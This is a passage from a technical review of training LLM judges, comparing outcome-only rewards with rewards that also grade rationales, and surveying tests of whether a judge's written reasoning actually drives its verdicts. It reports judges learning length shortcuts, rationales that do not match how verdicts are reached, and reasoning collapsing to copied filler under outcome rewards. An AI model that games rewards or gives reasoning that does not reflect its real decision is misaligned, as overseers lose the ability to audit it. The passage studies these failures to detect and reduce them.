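Lai and colleagues trained two judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a mixture of general, code, mathematics and HelpSteer3 preferences. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO, with the ordinary verdict-match reward. Each table cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right verdict with accepted rationale |
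|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |

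The 14B judge's rationales got worse, even though its accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. Its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points. On RewardBench 2, the share of pairs it judged correctly with an accepted rationale fell by 7.7 percentage points.

The 8B judge's spurious correctness fell by only 1.2 points on HelpSteer3, which could easily be chance. The test set has about 2,000 pairs and the judge got roughly 1,460 right, so each of its spurious correctness figures there has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its share of right verdicts with accepted rationales rose by 3.7, so training made it better at the whole task, including the rationales.

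Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome encourages superficial rules over sound judgment. The 14B results support this conclusion, but the 8B results do not support such a general claim. The only 8B result they cite for it is on PPE-Preference, where spurious correctness rose by 2.2 points.

The larger model's rationales may have worsened more because they started out better. Its spurious correctness was lower on all three benchmarks before training, and afterward the two judges were within about 3 points of each other on each. Perhaps this kind of training pulls rationales toward a similar level of quality, which for the 8B model was close to where it began. Or the 8B model may still have had something to learn about judging. The verdict-match reward reinforces sound reasoning when that reasoning improves accuracy, and the 8B model had more room to improve on RewardBench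 2. Two judges are too few to choose between these explanations, and the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

In a later study, *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on examples that they ranked mainly by whether the verdict was correct. Its score for matching the human reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic, including their order, rose slightly from 0.206 to 0.221. But they used supervised training and DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and they also considered the quality of the rationale when choosing examples. The result shows that training a judge toward correct verdicts need not make its reasons worse, but it is weak evidence about outcome-only training.

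### More than one good reason

Like the earlier comparison of finished judges, both methods penalize a judge for giving a good reason that the reference lacks. In the video game case, the judge pointed out before and after training that answer B misspelled the character's name, Valencia, as "Valcia". This is a real fault, but the judge got no credit for finding it because the annotators had not listed it.

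Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely fail their check. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 11.7% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that strong models would agree with the reference less often if there were many equally good ways to justify a verdict.

This reply is partly convincing because it shows that a capable judge can usually find the deciding factors without seeing the reference. It also suggests that alternative good reasons probably don't explain most of the 14B judge's 46.9%. But strong models might agree because they share habits of explanation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three AI judges and three people rate how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. On a scale where 0 is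 chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges agreed with each other at 0.41 and the people at 0.09. Each AI judge's correlation with the average human rating was only between 0.16 and 0.33. When people agree so little, their average is a noisy standard, which would weaken even an excellent judge's correlation with it. Still, the study shows that models can agree with each other while agreeing poorly with people.

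The other method has a similar weakness. In *Outcome Accuracy*, a second matcher gave nearly identical rationale consistency scores (R² = 0.983), and models ranked in much the same order on the creative writing pairs (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measurement is stable, but not that a reason missing from the checklist is a bad one.

### Gemini as author, grader and contestant

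In Lai and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or merged the reference rationales, served as the meta-judge, and was one of the models tested. It also had by far the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference.

The PPE-Preference result is the most suspicious. Gemini was right on only 62.7% of those pairs, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-14B, but when it was right, its rationale almost always passed. This is most likely because Gemini was comparing two explanations it had written itself for the same verdict. Strong models from other companies also did better on the two benchmarks where Gemini wrote the references from scratch. GPT-5's spurious correctness in thinking mode was 3.4% on RewardBench 2 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference, against 11.7% on HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments. The pairs also differ in difficulty,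 so this comparison is only suggestive.

Lai and colleagues instructed Gemini to write reference rationales that supported the known label in every case, and to cite minor factors such as tone or formatting if it found no important difference. Some labels are wrong or close to arbitrary, and the rationales for those pairs are after-the-fact justifications, so a judge that matches them has not necessarily reasoned well.

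Lai and colleagues checked the meta-judge, Gemini, by having people grade the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini's F1 score against the human grades was 0.904. That is good agreement, though a grader that passed every rationale would score about 0.75 if about 60% of them deserved to pass. The check covers only how well Gemini compares a rationale with a reference. It does not test the references that Gemini wrote from labels, or whether Gemini is more lenient toward its own writing.

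These problems undermine the ranking of models more than the before-and-after comparison. The same meta-judge scored each Qwen judge against the same references before and after training, so a general preference for Gemini's style would affect both scores. It could produce a false decline only if training made the judge's style less like Gemini's. Using a second meta-judge from another developer, with references written by people, would settle whether this happened.

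### Neither a match nor a mismatch is conclusive

A judge that fails to name the reference reasons may have used a shortcut. It may also have found another good reason, or checked the answers carefully and then summarized its findings badly. Outcome-only training does not penalize bad summaries. Neither of the February studies tried to determine which explanation was correct by changing the length or formatting of the answers and testing the same judges before and after training.

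A match can also be misleading. Rationale consistency doesn't penalize false reasons, so a judge could name two real faults, invent three more and still get full credit for the two. Sun and colleagues object more generally that a rationale can resemble the reference and still rest on unsupported claims. They propose grading rationales without a reference by combining three scores between 0 and 1.

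The soundness score depends on whether the answers support each of the judge's claims and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. For coverage, a separate model lists up to six important differences between the answers without seeing the judge's rationale, and the score depends on how many the judge addresses. Decision support measures whether the judge's findings justify its verdict even if every criterion it doesn't mention counts against that verdict. For science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the judge establishes that answer A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others, the worst-case margin for A is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, which becomes a score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't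 hide a failure on the third.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while answer B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two sampled rationales both ended in a verdict for A. One identified the conversion error and was graded 0.981. The other described five minutes as factually correct and preferred A largely for its presentation. It was graded 0.488, although its decision support score was perfect because the reasons it gave favored A.

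Sun and colleagues tested the grading by editing 2,000 judgments. The grade fell noticeably in 89.5% of cases when they inserted invented evidence and in 92.0% when they reversed the verdict, but in only 67.4% when they removed key issues. It also fell in 16.5% of cases when they added a true advantage of the losing answer, which should not have lowered it. Grading without a reference still depends on a model to identify which differences matter. GPT-4o-mini, which did this, found only 29.3% of the important differences in a set of 500 examples annotated by people.

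A rationale that supports the judge's verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* used a separate language model to infer which verdict each rationale implied. When judges disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of their rationales still implied the verdict they had given. Which judge looks best also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales agreed with its verdicts most often, at 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's rationales agreed with its verdicts only 70.9% of the time, but they covered the most of what the human annotators had written.

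Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their grades do not establish whether a rationale reflects how the judge reached its decision.

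## Testing whether the reasoning affects the verdict

A judge model can write reasons that match a human annotator's point for point and still have reached its verdict some other way. It generates the verdict from all the preceding text, which includes the question and the two answers as well as its own reasons. It can therefore base its verdict on those reasons or directly on the answers. If it relies directly on the answers, it would have reached the same verdict without writing the reasons.

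A poor reason can still decide a verdict. For example, a judge might write only that answer B "feels more complete" but switch to answer A when someone deletes that sentence.

Researchers can test in several ways whether a judge's reasoning affects its verdict, but each method can give misleading results. Most published results come from judges that were only prompted, or from trained models that perform other tasks.

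### Asking for the verdict alone

The easiest test is to have the judge give verdicts without reasons and see whether the verdicts change. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 13 prompted models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Each model compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. In one run it explained its reasoning before the verdict, and in the other it gave only the verdict. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

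The table gives the share of pairs on which the two orders produced conflicting verdicts, including pairs where one order produced a tie and the other a preference.

| Judge | Easy pairs, with reasons | Easy pairs, verdict only | Hard pairs, with reasons | Hard pairs, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
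| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

When they gave no reasons, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs and 7 of the 13 did on hard ones. Reasons that had no effect on verdicts would have left consistency unchanged, so these results count against the idea that judges' reasons generally do nothing. Even DeepSeek-V3, which became more consistent without reasons, seems to have changed some verdicts because of the reasons it wrote. However, the prompts also differed, and a new prompt can change verdicts by itself. Greater consistency also does not mean greater accuracy.

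Some models reason even when the prompt tells them not to. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, allowed 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and models that always think first used all 10 on reasoning and never gave a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, both among Feng and colleagues' 13 judges, also normally reason before their visible answer, so forbidding an explanation may have left most of their reasoning in place.

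Even if a judge's verdict after reasoning matches its quick verdict, the reasoning may still have affected it. Two unrelated verdicts on a pair match half the time by chance, and careful reasoning often confirms a first impression. The most informative pairs are those where the quick verdict is wrong, because a judge whose reasoning affects its verdicts should correct some of those errors.

### Cutting the reasons short

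A finer test stops the judge partway through its reasons and forces a verdict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* turns this into a score called causal importance of reasoning, or CIR:

CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model assigns its answer the same probability before reasoning as afterward, CIR is 0.

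The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 ReasoningGym tasks, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40. It ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. On a task involving a series of matrix operations, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. The most extreme example comes from Llama 3.2-3B, which the team trained on the same tasks. By the end of training, its reasoning on a logic puzzle called futoshiki consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

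To check whether the reasoning was unnecessary, the team trained separate models to answer directly. They did not simply forbid reasons, because a model trained to reason first has had no practice at answering directly. On average, the direct models were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the models trained with reasoning on tasks where the reasoning had scored poorly, but about 18 points less accurate on tasks where it had scored well.

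Outcome-only training does not always have this effect. CIR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 as accuracy went from 11% to 56%. These results fit the view that training strengthens reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer.

The 40 tasks are puzzles, calculations and text manipulations, and none resembles judging. The team also deliberately favored tasks with many possible answers over those with two. A pairwise judge that starts at chance can improve by at most 50 points, and trained judges usually improve by far less. For example, Lai and colleagues' 14B judge gained under 2 points on every benchmark. If the pattern from the 40 tasks holds for judging, most judges' gains fall in the range where written reasoning often lost its influence. That is a large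 extrapolation and needs a direct test.

The scores aren't comparable either, so a CIR of 0.1 would mean something quite different for a pairwise judge. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives its eventual answer almost no probability until the last moment can have a CIR close to 1. An undecided pairwise judge gives each verdict a 50% probability, so even if it decides only at the last moment, its CIR can't exceed about 0.31.

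Training before reinforcement learning also matters. The team took eight tasks where CIR had ended near zero and first trained the model to imitate a small number of worked examples of reasoning by o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without any. RM-R1 and Think-J began by imitating written reasoning, whereas JudgeLRM used reinforcement learning alone, so the three models may differ in how much their reasoning affects their verdicts.

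Truncation has a particular weakness with judges, because their reasoning often states a choice before the formal verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that once the reasoning has settled on a verdict, the verdict field only copies it. Cutting the text just before "Overall, B is better" might therefore change the result even if none of the earlier reasons mattered. Researchers need to find where the text first states a preference and look mainly at cuts before that point.

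### Rewriting the reasons

Changing the judge's reasons gives a researcher more control than removing them. The researcher can insert a false claim, substitute reasons from another pair of answers, or swap every mention of A and B while leaving the answers unchanged. If the judge relies on its reasons, swapping A and B in them should usually reverse its verdict.

A verdict that stays the same after the edit is harder to interpret. The altered reasons may have had no effect, or the judge may have checked them against the answers and detected a mismatch, as it should. If the verdict changes to match the altered reasons, that proves only that written reasons can influence the judge. Its original reasons might still have had no effect, because they agreed with a choice it had already made.

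An experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the weaker claim that written text can steer a judge. They had judges write criteria for each question and then apply the same criteria to every pair of answers. Conflicts between verdicts for the two answer orders fell by 16.1%. The criteria changed some verdicts, but this doesn't show that judges' usual written reasons have the same influence.

### Predicting the verdict from the reasons

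Another approach is to give the reasoning to a second model and have it work out the answer. *Outcome Rewards* calls its version sufficiency of reasoning, or SR. A program deletes any exact statement of the answer, then GPT-4o-mini reads the remaining reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. A low score means the reasoning is too vague to lead a reader to an answer without the question.

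SR fell on 17 of the 40 tasks after training. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the reader gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.97). Unlike CIR, SR tended to rise with accuracy.

When the test is applied to pairwise judges, a reader that guesses will give the same answer twice in half the cases, so an SR of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The program also has to delete sentences that announce a winner without deleting every mention of A and B, which would make the reasons unreadable.

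Even with these changes, the test measures how clearly the reasons point to a verdict, not whether the judge used them. A skilled justification written after the judge had already chosen would pass easily. The test is more useful when combined with truncation. If a reader can recover the verdict from the reasons but cutting them doesn't change the verdict, they probably explain it clearly but didn't affect it. If cutting them changes the verdict but a reader can't recover it, the judge is relying on something in the text that readers cannot follow.

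### Planting an irrelevant cue

A planted cue is a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as padding or a false label. The researcher adds it to one answer, checks whether the verdict moves, and then reads the reasons to see whether they mention it. The key figure is a share of the affected verdicts:

unmentioned cues = verdicts changed by the cue whose reasons omit it ÷ all verdicts changed by the cue

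In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) added cues to the inputs of five prompted judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most trials, the judges compared two paraphrased summaries of a document, labeled as if one came from a language model and the other from an older method that extracts sentences. The same language model had written both, so the labels gave no real information about quality. The team also swapped the labels, replaced them with a meaningless badge, and revealed the original labels after the judge had seen the swapped ones.

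All the movement in the verdicts went toward the summary that the labels favored when the original labels were used, but almost none did when the labels were exchanged. A simple preference for one label should have produced such movement in both cases, so the judges were probably also responding to something else. The measure is also a ratio, so it shows little about how much the verdicts moved overall. A judge that changed only one verdict in 1,000 would get the maximum score if that verdict moved toward the favored label.

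The results for padding are easier to interpret and closer to the length shortcut. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, between 4% and 11% of verdicts shifted toward that summary, depending on the judge. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the cue. But the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanations could not have influenced the verdicts.

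A different prompt made the judge quote evidence, score each summary from that evidence alone, and then give a verdict. With this prompt, padding changed at most 2% of verdicts. This suggests writing down evidence first can protect a judge, though comparing the two prompts is not entirely fair because the judges declared a tie in 82–94% of the unlabeled comparisons under this prompt and almost never under the plain one. Ties were sensible for such similar summaries, but a judge that must always pick a winner can't declare one. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

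Its measurements of the explanations are weaker. When labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations reportedly changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. This seems implausible, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be closer to opposite than to unrelated. More importantly, the team measured changes in wording, not how often the explanations acknowledged a cue's influence.

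A high share of unmentioned cues would show that the reasons are incomplete, but the reasons could still affect the verdict. For example, padding might lead a judge to look harder for merits in the longer answer, and the merits it writes down might then decide the verdict. In that case, the length bias would affect the verdict through the reasons, even though they don't mention length.

### Reading the verdict before the reasons

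The remaining method examines the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A researcher can record them after the judge has read both answers but before it writes anything, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the eventual verdict from them. If the probe does well on new pairs, the activations contained information that predicts the verdict before the judge wrote its reasons.

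Being able to predict a judge's verdict before it writes its reasoning doesn't prove that the verdict was already fixed. When one answer contains an obvious error, a judge that checks both answers step by step will nearly always find it, so its verdict is easy to predict even though it depends on the checking. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence on pairs where repeated runs of the judge reach different verdicts.

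In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied the activations of 64 open-weight evaluators. They distinguished three claims: a probe can read some information from the activations, changing the activations changes the verdict, and the judge used the information the probe found. They provide evidence for the first two and say the third remains open.

The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time on a test whose worse answers look better on the surface. Probes trained to predict those labels from the judges' activations were right 84.6% of the time. Length predicts the labels well on this test, so the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore held information about quality that their verdicts did not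 reflect. But the probes used activations from the point of the verdict and predicted the human label rather than the judge's verdict, so they can't show whether the verdict was already determined before the judge reasoned.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed the activations of 41 judge models while the models ran. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a pattern associated with length took the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a correlation between length and verdicts, because the researchers changed only the activations, not the answers being judged. But removing the length pattern did not improve the judges' agreement with people.

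An appendix table in the same paper lists about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", apparently the share of verdicts fixed before the reasoning is written. This would be the most relevant number in the study, but the paper does not explain how it was measured, so it deserves little weight.

*Will the Judge Flip?* used probes to predict, from activations before the verdict, which verdicts would change with the order of the answers. The probes worked for all four judges, and probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without adjustment. This too is evidence that the activations predict the changes, not that they cause them.

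*Cherry-pick Override* tried the seemingly simpler test of looking at the probabilities a judge gave to each of four possible verdicts. These did not show how close the decision had been, in either of two setups. When the judge had to reply with a single letter, the other three letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which is less than one in ten billion, and the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of words. When the judge reasoned first, the probabilities reflected a choice it had already put into words.

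### Testing one judge before and after training

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on the same judge before and after verdict-match training. Feng and colleagues came fairly close by comparing JudgeLRM with the models it started from. On hard pairs, the rate of conflicting verdicts between the two orders rose from 68.7% to 75.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version and fell from 81.5% to 64.3% for the 7-billion-parameter one. They did not also compare verdicts given without reasons, so these figures can't show whether training changed how much the reasoning affects the verdict.

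The missing experiment needs a judge saved before and after outcome-only training, and about 1,000 new pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Each pair appears in both orders and in three versions: unpadded, with the first answer padded, and with the second answer padded. The padding repeats what the answer already contains.

The researcher makes the judge give a verdict after 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning, and again just before the text first states a preference. If agreement with the final verdict rises from 70% to 97% across these cutoffs, that would mean the judge forms many of its decisions while writing. Agreement that starts at 95% and barely changes would mean that most verdicts were predictable before the judge wrote any reasoning. In a separate run, the researcher swaps A and B in the reasoning to see whether the verdict switches too.

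The researcher measures the effect of padding as the share of verdicts that move toward the padded answer minus the share that move away from it. If 180 of 1,000 verdicts move toward it and 60 move away, the net shift is 12%. Random changes mostly cancel out. The invented figures below show how the results would distinguish the main possibilities.

| Judge | Verdict without reasons matches final verdict | Net shift toward padding | Verdict follows exchanged reasons | Interpretation |
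|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 5% | 80% | Starting point |
| After training | 95% | 25% | 20% | Length shortcut with mostly decorative reasons |
| After training | 70% | 25% | 80% | Length shortcut that works through the reasons |
| After training | 95% | 5% | 20% | Mostly decorative reasons, but no stronger length shortcut |
| After training | 60% | 1% | 90% | More reliance on reasons and less on length |

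Reasons that don't affect the verdict are least worrying when the judge isn't using a shortcut, because it might have learned to recognize better answers without writing out its reasoning. Even then, the reasons can't be used to check how the judge decides. If a shortcut affects the verdict through the reasons, people reading them have some chance of noticing it, provided they know that "more thorough" may only mean "longer". The researcher should count phrases like "more thorough" separately from explicit mentions of length.

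With 1,000 pairs, a match rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 95% would be unmistakable. The share of unmentioned cues is harder to measure because it is calculated only from the verdicts that padding changes. With 100 such verdicts, the margin is about 10 points, and if padding rarely changes the judge's verdicts, there will be too few cases to study.

Training a second judge from the same starting model would help to identify the cause. One judge would learn from pairs in which the longer answer is usually better, and the other from pairs balanced by length. If the shift toward padding grows only in the first judge, the correlation between length and quality in its training data is the likely source. If the reasons lose their influence on the verdict in both judges, the reward is the more likely cause, since neither judge was rewarded for using them.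 Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

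## Rewarding sound reasons as well as right verdicts

Outcome-only training gives a judge the same reward for a right verdict whether its reasons are careful or empty. In early 2026, three groups changed the reward so that it also depends on the reasons. All three compare the judge's reasons with reference reasons, and none gives credit for good reasons that end in a wrong verdict. They differ most in how they treat a right verdict with poor reasons.

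### Three rewards applied to the same pair

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the verdict-match reward. In their method, RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), another language model extracts the core points from the judge's critique and from the human one, leaving out minor complaints. It then compares the two sets with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

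Precision is the share of the judge's points that the human also made, and recall is the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge then earns:

- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or lower
- 0 if the verdict is wrong

The size of the bonus, λ, lies between 0 and 1. An output in the wrong format earns −1.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces a hybrid reward, which multiplies two scores:

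reward = average precision × verdict match

The verdict match is 1 or 0. Average precision is high when the judge gives the annotators' reasons and lists them early. At each reason that matches the annotators' checklist, the program computes the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of reasons on the checklist.

Lai and colleagues use the strictest rule. In R-Align, the judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and the meta-judge accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise.

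The earlier request for ads for Tips shows the difference. The annotators preferred answer B and listed four faults. Suppose one rollout chooses B for its emoji and clear labels, reasons that match none of the four faults. A second rollout also chooses B and gives four reasons, of which the first, second and fourth each match a fault. Its precision and recall are both 3/4, so its F1 score is 0.75. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. A third rollout chooses A.

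The table shows the reward for each kind of rollout, assuming that λ is 0.5 and the meta-judge accepts the good reasons. The figures in brackets are the GRPO advantages in a group of eight rollouts, with four, two and two of the three kinds respectively. R-Align uses PPO, so its column shows the advantages its reward would give under GRPO.

| Rollout | Number in group | Verdict match only | RM-NLHF | Hybrid | R-Align |
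|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, poor reasons | 4 | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.23) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Right verdict, good reasons | 2 | 1 (+0.58) | 1.5 (+1.15) | 0.69 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.61) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

RM-NLHF still reinforces the right verdicts with poor reasons in this group, though less than before. In general, it does so whenever the share of wrong verdicts exceeds λ times the share of right verdicts with good reasons. The hybrid reward and R-Align discourage right verdicts with poor reasons as strongly as wrong verdicts.

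Under a strict reward such as R-Align's, a weak judge may learn nothing from the label, because right and wrong verdicts both receive 0 if none of the eight rollouts contains acceptable reasons. The hybrid reward reduces this problem, because even one matching reason earns some reward, and RM-NLHF avoids it. A weak judge might therefore learn faster from a lenient reward at first, as Ding and colleagues' mathematics models did.

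With all three rewards, the judge can learn from pairs on which every verdict is right. If four of eight correct rollouts give good reasons and the other four give none that match, each reward gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Outcome-only training gives all eight an advantage of zero.

The order of the reasons affects only the hybrid reward. If the three matching reasons in the example came third, fourth and fifth, after two irrelevant ones, average precision would fall from 0.69 to 0.36.

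### Why the graders need a reference

A meta-judge could decide whether a critique is sound by reading only that critique, which would remove the need for human reasons. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 49 labeled critiques mentioned earlier. Three models graded each critique directly, then graded it again by comparing its core points with the human critique.

| Grader | Accuracy when judging the critique directly | Accuracy when comparing core points (F1) |
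|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

Comparison with a human critique helped all three models, especially the weaker ones. The models then only had to judge whether two texts make the same point, which is easier than judging whether a criticism is correct and important. The team chose GPT-5-mini for training because it cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini.

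The sample is small, and 27% is oddly low for a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o-mini may have approved nearly every critique, most of which were flawed. If it approved all 49, only 13 were sound, and a grader that rejected everything would have scored 73%. Gemini's 92% would still be clearly better than that baseline, but its 73% for direct judging would not.

R-Align's meta-judge also has a reference to compare with. Sun and colleagues do without one, but they avoid asking a model for a single overall opinion. They combine the three-part grade described earlier with the correctness of the verdict, and rank sampled judgments by the result:

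total = (*O* + λ*Q*) ÷ (1 + λ)

*O* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *Q* is the grade for the rationale, and λ is between 0 and 1. Any right verdict therefore ranks above any wrong one, and judgments with the same verdict rank by the quality of their rationales. The judge first imitates the best judgments, then learns by DPO to prefer better ones to worse ones. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs contrast two right verdicts with rationales of different quality.

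### Extending human critiques to unannotated pairs

Few preference datasets include human critiques. In Wang and colleagues' training data, 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs (22%) have them, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available.

MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads the question, the two answers and the judge's critique, and predicts a reward between 0 and 1 + λ. Before the judge's training begins, MetaRM learns from eight sampled critiques for each annotated pair. Each training step then runs as follows:

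1. The judge produces rollouts for both annotated and unannotated pairs.
2. GPT-5-mini compares the critiques on annotated pairs with the human ones, which gives their rewards.
3. MetaRM learns from these new examples by reducing the squared error of its predictions.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques on unannotated pairs.
5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards by GRPO.

On an unannotated pair, a wrong verdict still earns 0. A right verdict earns 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is higher, so a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3 and a prediction of 0.6 gives a reward of 1.

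The team calls this method "online" because its third step updates the MetaRM. Training changes how the judge writes, so a fixed MetaRM has to score critiques unlike those it learned from. The fixed version's accuracy declined during training, while the updated version's stayed high.

To measure the benefit, the team hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and trained judges on that half with different rewards. The table gives their average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

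| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen 7B judge | Llama 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict match only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict match plus bonus from a fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict match plus bonus from an updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM's prediction alone | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Using MetaRM raised scores, and updating it added less than a point more. Updating it too aggressively gave the Qwen judge an average of 54.1%, which was worse than leaving it fixed. Dropping the direct check of the verdict made little difference to the Qwen judge but lowered the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%.

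Training with the critique bonus on the annotated half of the data and only the verdict reward on the other half did even worse than outcome-only training on both halves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, since good critiques received extra reward on some pairs but not on others. Developers who have critiques for only part of their data therefore can't assume that adding them will help.

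### Accuracy compared with outcome-only training

The table compares verdict accuracy after outcome-only training with accuracy after training that also considers the reasons. The two judges in each row started from the same model and used the same source of data. The rows use different tests, so scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Method and judge | Test | Outcome-only | Reasons included |
|---|---|---|---|
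| Hybrid reward, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Hybrid reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| RM-NLHF, Qwen 7B | Seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE-Preference | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE-Preference | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 60.9% | 64.1% |
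| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 51.2% | 54.8% |

The printed RM-NLHF average of 64.8% doesn't match its seven scores, so this report recalculates it from them. The correction shrinks the method's advantage over outcome-only training from 3.2 points to 1.9. It also nearly erases the apparent benefit of training MetaRM only on HelpSteer3, since an alternative that included the unannotated pairs averaged 63.3%.

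The hybrid reward produced the largest gains, mostly on JudgeBench. The 14-billion-parameter judge's score there rose from 70.0% to 79.1%, and the 30-billion-parameter judge's rose from 75.7% to 82.0%, a gain of 22 of the benchmark's 350 pairs. On RM-Bench, the hybrid reward did not improve on the larger outcome-only judge's 95.9% in mathematics, but it raised that judge's chat score from 68.7% to 74.9%. This pattern fits the earlier argument that outcome-only training works best where careful checking is reliable.

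During training, the hybrid-reward judges and the outcome-only judges matched the labels about equally often, but their accuracy differed on other benchmarks. This would be expected if the outcome-only judges had learned rules that fit the training data but don't carry over. However, a checklist of human reasons also contains far more information than a single label, so the hybrid-reward judges may have improved because they learned more about what people look for. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

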